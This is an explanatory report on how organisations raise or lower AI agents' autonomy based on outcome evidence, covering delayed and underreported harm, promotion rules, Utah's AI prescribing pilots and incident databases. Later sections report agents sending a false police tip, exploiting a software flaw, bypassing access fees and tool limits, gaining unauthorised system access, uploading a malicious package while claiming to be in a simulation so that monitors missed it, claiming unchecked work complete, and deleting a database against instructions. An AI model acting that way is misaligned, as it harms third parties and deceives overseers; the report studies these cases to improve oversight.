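# Gating AI agent autonomy on outcome signals that arrive late or never

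## What does it mean to gate an agent's autonomy on outcomes?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with outside effects, such as paying a bill, prescribing a drug or changing code. Whoever deploys one must decide which actions it may take alone and which a person must approve first. The set of actions that need no approval is the agent's autonomy level. Organisations often start an agent at a low level and raise it as the agent's record grows. A gate is the rule for when to move the agent to a higher level, called a promotion, or to a lower one, called a demotion.

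Gating an agent's autonomy on outcomes means deciding how much autonomy it gets based on the results of its earlier actions. An outcome signal is later evidence that an action did or did not cause harm, such as a complaint, an injury report or a chargeback (a card payment that the bank reverses after the customer disputes it). Outcomes are appealing as evidence because the purpose of requiring approval for an agent's actions is to prevent harm. But the signals arrive late, and for many harms they never arrive. An organisation that takes its agent's record at face value can therefore give the agent more autonomy because nobody has counted its harms yet.

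### Levels, and moves between them

Several research groups have published scales of autonomy. One of them, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), sorts agents by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time. At level 3 the agent leads, and the user is a consultant who gives feedback and preferences. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it meets an obstacle, such as a missing password or a consequential step that needs the user's approval. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read activity logs and shut the agent off in an emergency.

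Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and request, would work at each of the five levels. An operator can keep even a very capable agent at a low level for as long as they like. Gating depends on this separation, because if capability determined autonomy, the operator would have nothing to decide.

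*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used agents and placed chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. One product can span several levels, often depending on the type of action. Some browser agents, for example, work alone until they reach a login or a payment, and only then ask the user.

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) distinguishes a scale, which describes levels of autonomy, from a gate, which must specify how an agent moves between them. It proposes a gate for each skill, with promotion only on evidence and a recorded human authorisation, and automatic demotion when quality falls. What counts as evidence varies a good deal among the rules now in use.

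Many agents also gain autonomy without any written rule. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic reads this as a gradual build-up of trust, though some users may just be changing a default they never liked. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so they are still watching it. But their trust can reflect only the harm they have noticed, a weakness this informal gate shares with formal ones.

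### From a harmful action to a confirmed report

Suppose an agent pays the same bill twice from a customer's bank account. The harm is immediate, but it enters the agent's record only after the customer notices the second payment and reports it, and someone confirms the error and attributes it to the agent. Each step takes time, and if any step doesn't happen, the error is never recorded against the agent.

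US rules for consumer payments show how long an outcome can take to confirm. According to Benton (2025) in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, a customer has 60 days to report an error, counted from when the bank sends the first statement showing it. The bank then has 10 business days to investigate, which it can extend to 45 calendar days, or to 90 for certain cases such as point-of-sale debit-card purchases. An error in a card purchase made at the start of a monthly statement period could therefore take about six months to confirm, even if the customer and the bank both meet their deadlines. These are legal limits, not typical delays, which vary widely between fields.

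The reporting delay is the time from the action until the report arrives. Investigating the report takes more time, so a gate that counts only confirmed errors responds later than one that counts complaints.

In the sociology of law, *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980–81) divides the path from injury to dispute into naming (the person perceives the injury), blaming (the injury becomes a grievance) and claiming (the grievance becomes a dispute). It describes all three stages as "subjective, unstable, reactive, complicated, and incomplete", and the outcome signal can disappear at any of them. A customer who never opens the statement does not name the double payment. Another assumes she pressed the button twice and blames nobody. A third knows what happened but makes no claim because the sum is too small to justify an hour on the telephone.

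Epidemiologists face the same problem when they count infections. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* distinguishes infected people who never seek care from those who see a doctor but whose cases never reach the surveillance system. For an agent, the first group corresponds to customers who never contact support, and the second to customers whose complaints a support clerk settles with a refund and never logs. The distinction matters because an organisation can capture the second group by keeping better records, but not the first.

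An agent's record that contains only upheld claims will also omit real harms for which the claim failed or came too late. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that one US consumer payment law presumes a transfer is authorised once the consumer has given an agent credentials to make payments, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. The customer in the example could therefore report a real loss and still lose the claim. Credit cardholders have more grounds for a claim, since they may dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Under the official commentary in the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, a bank need not follow the error procedure for a notice that arrives after the 60 days, although separate liability rules still protect customers against unauthorised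 transfers.

Harm is hardest to trace to an agent when the victim is an outsider. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim has the harmful messages or traffic, the company hosting the underlying model has logs tied to customer accounts, and neither can link the two alone. In one of its examples, a misconfigured price-monitoring agent overwhelms another firm's service, and that firm can see the requests but not who is responsible for them. Investigators can trace such cases, but only slowly and one at a time. Often the victim will not know that an agent was involved. For 21 of the 30 agents they studied, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI, and six of the 30 imitate ordinary human web traffic. Tracing harm is easier for a company whose agent pays from its own customers' accounts,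 because the company's logs tie each payment to the agent.

The reporting probability, *r*, is the chance that a harmful action is ever reported. It is the product of the chances that a case passes each step toward a report, given that it passed the step before. *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario* multiplies the proportions of cases captured along the public-health reporting chain in this way. Because the chances multiply, *r* can be low even when no single step looks especially bad. If four steps each pass on 75% of cases, only about 32% reach the end. If a gate counts only confirmed and attributed reports, *r* also has to include the chances of confirmation and attribution.

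### How many reports to expect

Delay and underreporting combine in one formula:

**expected reports = actions × harm rate × reporting probability × share of delays already elapsed**

The harm rate is the true fraction of actions that cause harm. The last term is the fraction of eventual reports that have had time to arrive, averaged over all actions, old and new. Dividing both sides by the number of actions gives the recorded harm rate, which is the true rate multiplied by two fractions. Unless both equal one, the record makes the agent look safer than it is. The formula assumes that harms share the same *r* and the same pattern of delay. If large losses are reported sooner and more reliably than small ones, an organisation should apply the formula to each kind of harm separately.

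The formula also explains why "no report yet" is weak evidence that an action was harmless. The action may have been harmless, it may have caused harm that someone will report next month, or it may have caused harm that nobody will ever report. All three look identical in the log on the day of the decision. An action is pending if no harm has been reported but it is still recent enough for a report to come. Statisticians use the term censoring for the general situation, in which we know only that an event had not happened by the time observation stopped. Waiting allows time for some pending harms to be reported, but it doesn't help distinguish harmless actions from those whose harm will never be reported.

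### An invented example: the payments agent

This invented example illustrates the arithmetic. A company runs a payments agent that takes 1,000 actions a week, of which 0.5% are harmful. People report 30% of the harms, so *r* is 0.3. The delay for reported harms is exponentially distributed with a mean of four weeks, so the chance that the report has arrived by age *a*, in weeks, is 1 − e^(−a/4). The company will promote the agent if its harm rate is under 0.2%. The agent's true rate is two and a half times that limit, so it should fail.

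After four weeks the agent has taken 4,000 actions, 20 of them harmful. For actions exactly four weeks old, 63.2% of the reports that will ever arrive are expected to have arrived. Most of the actions are newer, so the average share is lower. It is 58% for actions from the first week, 12% for those from the last week, and 36.8% over all four weeks. The expected number of reports is therefore 4,000 × 0.005 × 0.3 × 0.368, or about 2.2. The company divides 2.2 by 4,000, gets a harm rate of 0.055%, and promotes the agent.

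The other 3,998 or so actions have no report against them. About 3,980 were harmless, roughly 4 caused harm that someone will report later, and 14 caused harm that nobody will report. The company has logged 4,000 actions, but its effective exposure is only about 441. Effective exposure is the number of actions, each weighted by the chance that any harm it caused would have been reported by now (here 4,000 × 0.3 × 0.368).

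If the company waited to judge these 4,000 actions until it had received every report it would ever get, it would have 6 reports, an apparent rate of 0.15%, and the agent would still pass. The agent would also pass if people reported every harm but the company still decided at week four, because only about 7 reports would have arrived by then, an apparent rate of 0.18%.

| | Decision after four weeks | Decision after all reports have arrived |
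|---|---|---|
| People report 30% of harms | 2.2 reports, 0.055%: passes | 6 reports, 0.15%: passes |
| People report every harm | 7.4 reports, 0.18%: passes | 20 reports, 0.5%: fails |

So either error alone is enough to get this agent through the gate, and the company has to correct both. The error from delay shrinks as time passes, and a company that knows its usual delays can also adjust for the reports still to come. Waiting doesn't fix underreporting, so someone has to look for unreported problems, for instance through an audit that thoroughly checks randomly chosen actions, whether or not anyone complained.

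At week four, the apparent harm rate is only 11% of the true rate, so an agent would on average pass with any true rate below about 1.8%, nine times the limit the company believes it has set. These are expected values, and actual counts will vary.

### Costs now, harm later

Organisations have an incentive to leave a gate this lax in place. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that the burden of friction is immediate and visible, while the harm from an unauthorised action arrives later and indirectly, and is usually labelled as something else, such as an edge case or a hallucination. They do not think better instruments alone can fix this, because the consequences of a deleted record or a completed transaction unfold over time, involve several parties and are hard to trace back to the agent. Teams that work to ordinary product metrics will therefore underweight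 harm even if they care about it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent now, by default, uses an automated check to block risky actions instead of asking users to approve each action. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, many of them probably by reflex. Users at business customers that adopted the new mode shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The approval step also did little for safety. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, people caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the automated check caught 89%.

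That evidence suggests the change is sensible and that human approval shouldn't be treated as a gold standard. But the safety evidence comes from planted commands, simulated attacks and an AI model's grading of sessions that a safety system had flagged. These are proxies, quick signals used in place of the slow outcome. They are good at catching a command that looks dangerous when it is issued, but much less good at catching a plausible change that causes a loss six weeks later. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

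The same imbalance is starker at the invented payments company. Approving 1,000 payments a week takes staff time from the first week, and the manager who pays for that time has a strong reason to want to end the approvals. That manager will never learn about 14 of the 20 harmful payments in the first month, and the customers will bear the loss.

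## What do promotion rules now in use count as evidence?

Most promotion rules published in 2026, whether they run in production or exist only on paper, count what a reviewer or an automated check can see when the agent acts or soon afterwards. Operators therefore don't have to wait for complaints and chargebacks. But this evidence leaves out harm from actions that looked harmless at the time, unless the rule has another way to count it.

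### A gate built on corrections

*The Digital Apprentice*, a framework that promotes an agent one skill at a time, defines its promotion rule in equations. Each skill starts in observation, where the agent produces no output. After a set number of sessions, a person can let the agent produce drafts in a sandbox, where a supervisor reviews every one. At the next tier, drafts can be executed, but a person must approve each one before it has any outside effect. At the top tier, the agent acts alone and people step in only for exceptions.

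The evidence for moving up from the sandbox is the correction rate. The operator groups a skill's outputs into windows of *N* consecutive outputs and calculates, for each window:

**correction rate = outputs that a person had to correct ÷ all outputs in the window**

A skill moves up a tier when all of these conditions hold:

- The correction rate in the current window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
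- The correction rate in the current window is no higher than a fixed ceiling.
- If the operator has a validated automated quality scorer, a set proportion of the outputs in the window reach its pass mark.
- A person authorises the promotion, and the system records the authorisation.

The system automatically demotes a skill when its correction rate passes a demotion threshold, or when the agent's inputs look too different from those it has handled before. To move up again, the skill must meet every condition again and receive a new authorisation. Operators choose the window size, the ceiling and the demotion threshold.

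The comparison with three windows earlier is supposed to separate real improvement from ordinary variation, but it does this poorly. The invented payments agent makes 1,000 payments a week, 0.5% of them harmful. If each window is one week, and reviewers correct every harmful payment and nothing else, they will make about five corrections a week, with no trend. The current week will still have fewer corrections than the week three windows earlier about 44% of the time, by chance alone. An agent that reviewers never correct can't meet the condition, because its number of corrections can't fall below zero.

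So the rule's effectiveness depends mostly on where the ceiling is set. If the payments company set it at 0.2%, its limit for harm, the agent would satisfy both conditions by luck about one week in nine. With weekly checks, it would probably be promoted within a few months, unless the person who authorises promotions looked at more than the latest window.

A correction also records only what the reviewer could see. Suppose the payments agent pays a bill on Tuesday and again on Friday. Unless Friday's screen also shows Tuesday's payment, the reviewer sees a genuine bill with the right amount and payee, and approves it. The customer complains three weeks later, but the equations have no term for harm that someone reports after the window has closed, and no estimate of harm that nobody reports. The paper does address a different weakness, that a low correction rate may come from a reviewer who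 has stopped checking, and recommends planting known errors from time to time.

The rule is also untested. In the paper's experiment, an AI judge scored outputs on 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and the mean score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system absorbed a professional's methods. This is evidence about output quality, but the paper reports no promotions or demotions, so nobody can yet tell how often the rule promotes the wrong skill.

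### Rules for networks, code, trading and office work

Other publications from 2026 use different evidence. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair a large cloud provider's network. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) proposes autonomy levels for coding agents. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) presents a system that recalculates an agent's authority whenever the evidence for that authority changes, and tests it in simulated trading. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) outlines autonomy levels for agents that do a company's sales, support and other office work.

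| Field | What counts | Over what window | Pending or unreported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional skills (the correction-rate rule above) | Reviewers' corrections, and quality scores if available | *N* outputs, compared with three windows earlier | No provision |
| Network repair | Successful repairs, repair time, unnecessary actions, rollbacks, human overrides | A minimum period of unstated length | A watch period after each repair; nothing for faults that appear later |
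| Coding | Whether a check ran after the last edit, and whether credentials leaked | None stated | Later evidence from production can demote; nothing for unreported defects |
| Trading | Whether the evidence is valid and fits present conditions | Continuous | Depends on the system observing the change |
| Office work | A person's judgement for promotion, severe regressions for demotion | None stated | Left open |

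The network rule comes closest to waiting for outcomes. A separate verification agent checks the equipment after each repair and watches for a relapse during a "bake-in period", whose length the operator sets. If the check fails, the system undoes the repair. Malik requires an agent to stay within the thresholds on all five measures before it moves up. A high failure rate in one category of incident demotes the agent for that category, and a spike in failures across all categories can return the whole system to advice only.

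A watch period suits this field because network equipment produces readings whether or not anyone complains. The agents reportedly resolve over 90% of well-understood failures without human help and make needless repairs in fewer than 5% of cases, none with an effect that customers could see. But if a repair caused a fault that emerged after the watch period, the repair would still be recorded as a success unless an engineer traced the fault back to it. A payments agent's harms take weeks to surface and depend on customers' complaints to be noticed, so the same design would need a watch period of months and would still miss most of them.

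Khan and K S propose gates for coding agents that count checks as evidence that work is done, because agents often claim completion without one. In 45 working sessions of one developer with one coding product, they estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended with no check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing, 186 had no check between the edit and the claim. Under the proposed gates, an agent may hand back work without approval of each step only if every completion claim is backed by a check or flagged. Agents may build on one another's work only if at least 95% of completion claims are backed by a check, compared with 42.2% in the sessions studied.

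These gates would usefully stop an agent from earning autonomy on its own claims alone. But "verified" in this scheme means only that a check ran, not that the code is correct. The prototype doesn't record whether the check passed, so a failed test currently counts as proof. Khan and K S put this first on their list of repairs. Their data also suggest that a check at hand-back may come too early to reveal some defects. When a later session reused files from an earlier one, the median gap was 8.8 days, so a defect that affects only the next piece of work could go unnoticed for more than a week after the gate accepted the first.

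In Shajari's system, which doesn't count cases, evidence supports an agent's authority only if it is both valid and applicable to present conditions. A test of a trading agent in calm markets remains valid when prices start to swing, but it no longer applies, so the system can cut the agent's position limits or require approval for each trade. If an order approved before the change is still queued, the system rejects it at the point of execution.

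Unlike a running tally, this accounts for the way a long record loses its relevance when the model, its tools or its surroundings change. It helps less with slow harm. As Shajari acknowledges, the protection depends on the system observing the relevant change. The system cannot observe a loss that nobody has reported, so the agent keeps the same authority.

In the office-work proposal, Larsen and Moghaddam assign each skill one of four levels: the agent drafts without executing, executes after approval, executes while a person spot-checks a sample, or executes freely with audits afterwards. Only a person may raise a level, and a simple program may lower it after a severe regression. They are the most candid about what they haven't settled, writing that how outcomes should otherwise change a level "is open". They keep some actions under approval whatever the record, including legal commitments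 and refunds above a threshold, which sensibly avoids relying on evidence that may never come. Yet they also suggest time to full autonomy as the headline measure for a first deployment, checked against regression and rollback rates. Managers who judge a team by that measure give it a reason to promote a skill before its slow harms appear.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

In Utah, companies use staged gates for AI systems that prescribe drugs to real patients, under agreements with the state. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can arrange for regulators not to enforce particular licensing rules for 12 months while a company tests an AI system and reports on it. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions from a list of 191 common drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric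 maintenance drugs, such as antidepressants. Nolla Health's system goes further and issues first prescriptions, for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla's pilot is one of three the state added in October 2026.

At both Doctronic and Legion, a physician first reviews each decision before it takes effect, then reviews decisions afterwards, and finally reviews only samples. Doctronic's stages come from its proposal in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025. The Utah Department of Commerce lists Legion's stages in a summary of that agreement. Lund (2026) reports in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* that Nolla's pilot will also have three stages.

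| Company | Physician reviews before issue | Physician reviews after issue | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | A random sample each month |

Legion and Doctronic are both judged on measures other than patients' health. Legion's system must agree with the physician on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement lists measures but sets no pass marks. The first stage measures the share of eligible requests that the system approves, how often it agrees with physicians, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. The second stage adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human doctor, and the third adds customer satisfaction and speed.

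The published stages are also defined by a number of cases, with no minimum time. Doctronic's renewals last 30, 60 or 90 days, so a busy service could take 250 patients through the first stage before any of them had finished the renewed supply. That hasn't happened. The pilot went live in January 2026 and was still in its first stage in late April, with a physician approving every renewal. The state wants "consistent safety" before the second stage begins, which leaves the decision to officials' judgement.

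An agreement threshold can be too loose when the main concern is rare harm. Suppose the company in the invented payments example adopted Legion's pass marks. More than 98% agreement on 250 payments allows up to four disagreements, and more than 99% on 1,000 allows up to nine. At a harm rate of 0.5%, the agent would make on average about one harmful payment in the first 250 and five in the next 1,000. Even if reviewers caught every harmful payment and objected to nothing else, the agent would have about a 96% chance of passing both stages, which would take about nine days. By then, customers would have made only about 12% of their eventual reports about the 1,000 payments that went out without prior approval.

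The agent passes because a 99% threshold allows disagreement on almost 1% of cases, while the company wants harm below 0.2%. The thresholds may suit Legion better, since a physician can disagree with a renewal that would not have harmed the patient. But an organisation that borrows them needs to consider how much harm the permitted disagreements could involve, and how much it can conclude from a few hundred cases.

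### What agreement with a physician measures

Agreement with physicians has several advantages as evidence. It arrives within hours or days, and in the first stage the review that produces it also protects the patient. It also compares the AI system with the care patients would otherwise get, which is not always thorough. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes clinics in which a covering clinician works through a queue of renewal requests with little individual review, and notes that pharmacists in most US states may dispense an emergency refill on the dispensing history alone. Agreement with physicians is strong, though incomplete, evidence of whether the AI system decides about as well as present practice.

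But a physician and an AI system can agree and both be wrong, especially if they work from the same information. The memorandum contrasts a full health record, which includes laboratory results and other doctors' notes, with a dispensing record, which lists only the drugs a patient has collected. If a patient's kidneys had weakened since the last prescription without the patient knowing, neither the dispensing record nor the patient's answers would show it. A physician who reviewed the renewal from those sources would approve it, as the AI system did, and the gate would count the case as a success. The memorandum acknowledges that missing information matters most in the care of chronic illness, the kind of care Doctronic's pilot covers. It adds that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, which reduces the risk.

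TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that clinicians agreed with most of the system's renewal recommendations in the pilot's first five months. The meaning of such a rate depends on what happens to the disagreements. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explains that reviewers analyse each disagreement and score its risk.

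A second review of disagreements is a good way to learn how serious they are, and it sometimes shows that the physician made the mistake. But when only disagreements get a second review, counting those decided in the AI system's favour as agreements distorts the agreement rate, because the review can raise the rate but never lower it.

An earlier study cited in Doctronic's proposal illustrates how much reviewing only the disagreements can raise an AI system's score. The study compared the company's AI system with clinicians in 500 remote urgent-care consultations, and their leading diagnoses matched in 81% of cases. Experts then reviewed the other cases and judged the AI system's performance superior in 36.1% of them. Adding those cases to the matches would raise the rate to about 88%. The proposal doesn't mention a similar review of the matching cases, some of which may have been shared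 mistakes. If experts had reviewed those too and rejected 5% of them, the rate would fall to about 84%. To get a fair rate, reviewers also need to check a random sample of the matching cases, without knowing which cases matched.

A single agreement rate can also hide poor performance on the less common decision. Suppose an AI system approves 95 of every 100 requests, and physicians agree with 98% of the approvals but only 60% of the five refusals. The combined rate is still about 96%. A wrong approval keeps a patient on an unsuitable drug, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient without a drug they need. Wrong refusals matter because missed medication can be dangerous, and the memorandum cites an estimate that links failure to take medication as prescribed to about 125,000 US deaths a year. Doctronic's agreement sensibly requires the company to report agreement separately for approvals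 and refusals.

### How harm to patients enters the record

The Utah agreements require the companies to report adverse outcomes, but no promotion threshold depends on outcomes. Doctronic must tell the state about user complaints and about any adverse health outcome from a renewal "of which [Doctronic] becomes aware". It must also give every user a telephone number or web address for complaints to the state. Legion's monthly reports must cover complaints and adverse outcomes.

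Both routes depend on somebody linking the patient's problem to the renewal and reporting it. A patient who feels dizzy on a renewed blood-pressure drug may blame age or the weather and call nobody. Another may see a local doctor, who changes the prescription and has no reason to notify the company that renewed it. Doctronic could comply fully with its agreement and still never hear of either case.

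About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded that neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incident. Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements between its system and the clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. This is mildly reassuring, but physicians were approving every renewal at that point, so the record doesn't show how the system would do without them. The reports are also subject to the delay and underreporting that affect any agent's record. The office was suitably cautious in its May memorandum, writing that the safety and effectiveness of such renewals "currently cannot be characterized with confidence", in part because nobody knows how the patients who choose the service differ from others.

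Doctronic's proposal includes a systematic annual review of clinical outcomes in its third stage. However, the agreement lasts only 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. The first review might therefore come only when the agreement is ending, long after the decisions to loosen oversight. The state has also agreed that data collection should focus on core safety measures at first and expand to public-health outcomes later.

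The most promising checks in the Utah documents are ones the office proposed in May for riskier drugs, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. For two anticoagulants and an antiplatelet drug, the system would ask about signs of bleeding before every refill and pass any positive answer to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90 and twice a year after that. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a physician at day 60 and then every quarter. Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list.

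These measures protect individual patients, but they could also serve as evidence for a gate, though the memorandum doesn't propose using them that way. They check for harm after it would have had time to appear, whether or not the patient suspects that the renewal caused it. If Doctronic recorded the findings and linked each one to the renewal before it, the state would have an outcome signal much less prone to underreporting.

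### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that renewals are not routine, because each one requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and look for side effects and new drug interactions. Without that review, they wrote, patients may stay on outdated or inferior treatment "for months or years".

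The state declined the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office said the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the system must ask about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients must see a physician at regular intervals. The state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. The two offices invited the board to examine the data with them, especially how often the system agreed with physicians and how often it escalated cases to them.

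The reply answers the demand for immediate suspension well, because the risk to patients is probably close to that of an ordinary clinic as long as a physician approves each renewal. It answers the board's medical argument less well, since the review that makes the first stage safe ends when the system is promoted. The agreement rate on offer does not resolve the board's concern about patients whose treatment slowly stops being right for them, because it records only what a physician thought on the day of the renewal.

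The board's position is weaker if clinics often approve renewals from a queue, as the office's memorandum maintains, because many patients then do not receive the careful reassessment that the letter describes, and suspending the pilot would not give it to them. To settle the matter, the state would need to follow patients for months after their renewals and compare them with similar patients who renewed in the usual way. An outside party could do this well, since the company itself supplied the analyses of disagreements in Doctronic's pilot. Utah announced outside evaluators alongside the pilots it added in October (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

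## How late do reports of harm arrive, and how many never come?

In the invented payments example, people report 30% of the agent's harms, after four weeks on average. Nobody appears to have published either figure for a real agent in commercial use. The best evidence on delay comes from a developer that searched its own logs and found unwanted actions months after they happened. The closest evidence on reporting rates comes from older fields such as drug safety, road crashes and aviation, where people report between about 4% and 91% of harms.

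### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was running an automated test in which it invented and carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a police site that collects information from the public. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

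The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic made the case public on 9 October, along with several others, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

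Anthropic found these cases in an internal review. The police had not complained about the false tip because they did not know about it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), they learned of it from Anthropic and then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police had therefore held the evidence for 81 days. The spam filter limited the harm but also kept them from noticing the tip, so a complaint would probably still not have arrived if Anthropic had waited for one.

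For a gate, which has to predict what an agent will do next, this near miss is almost as informative as a harm. Nobody read the tip, so it did no harm and there was nothing to complain about. But the model could not have predicted that the tip would go to spam, and the same action on a site with a weaker filter could have wasted days of detectives' time.

The case also shows that a delay can depend on either customers or the company. In the payments example, it depends on how quickly customers notice a problem and complain, which the company can do little about. When nobody complains, it depends on how soon the company searches for problems, and the company can shorten it by searching every week. A gate should record how each harm was found, because the first thorough search will make the agent's record look suddenly worse even if its behaviour hasn't changed.

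### Searches miss cases too

An earlier Anthropic investigation, published in September 2026, gives some idea of how much a search can miss. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But the scan relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic found these in August because it was assembling material for an outside review by METR, an independent evaluator. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone undetected for at least six months.

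Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is reassuring about the most serious kind of incident, given how many transcripts the search covered. But recovering four known cases is a weak test of how many unknown ones a search would catch. A search with an independent 80% chance of catching each such incident would still recover all four about 41% of the time. Anthropic also already understood these four cases, so its staff had a good idea of what to look for.

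Some harms may be hard to find because the agent has explained them away, and a search that relies on the agent's own account of its actions will tend to miss them. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the three main incidents. The monitors missed the one that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated that claim as true.

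These searches were possible because Anthropic keeps transcripts of its own tests. The payments company could likewise search its logs for bills paid twice. But it could not find a payment to a fraudulent supplier that way if the invoice looked genuine, because the evidence of fraud would be outside its logs.

### What incident databases count

Public databases of AI incidents cover many companies, but they contain only cases that somebody noticed, connected to an AI system and made public. The best known, the AI Incident Database, depends on voluntary submissions, and most of its top contributors come from civil society, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

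Abraham, Chen and colleagues, in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested in 2026 how well this database tracks risk. They borrowed from the surveillance of epidemics and divided the life of an AI risk into six phases. Autonomous vehicles offered a rare chance to check the results, because California requires companies to report incidents to its Department of Motor Vehicles. They inferred the phases once from the voluntary database alone and compared them with the state's mandatory data. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

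**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The result was 0.062. For example, if the two sources would agree 30% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.062 would mean they agreed about 34% of the time.

This figure compares phases of risk, not individual crashes, so we can't use it to work out what share of crashes the database lacks. Missing reports may not be the only reason for the poor match, since experts who read the same data recovered boundaries between periods that the statistical method had missed. Still, the result weakens the case for running an automatic gate on public incident counts. Abraham and colleagues point out that such counts mix the true rate of harm with the scale of deployment, reporting lag and media attention. Most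 kinds of AI agent also have no equivalent of California's mandatory data, so nobody could check such a gate for them.

A database of agent incidents shows the effect of selection more directly. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of events disclosed since 2022 and notes how each came to light and whether anyone was actually harmed.

| How the case came to light | Records | Records with actual harm |
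|---|---|---|
| Attacks or attempted attacks in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failures with no attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosures and research demonstrations | 285 | 5 (2%) |

Across the registry, 38% of records involve actual harm, but that share mostly reflects the mix of sources. If researchers published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations with the same results, it would fall to about 24%, even though no agent would be safer.

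The row for safety failures is the most relevant to gating because it covers agents that went wrong without an attacker. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. The 95% figure probably overstates how often such failures cause harm, because harmless ones rarely become public. People have little reason to write about an agent that almost deletes a database.

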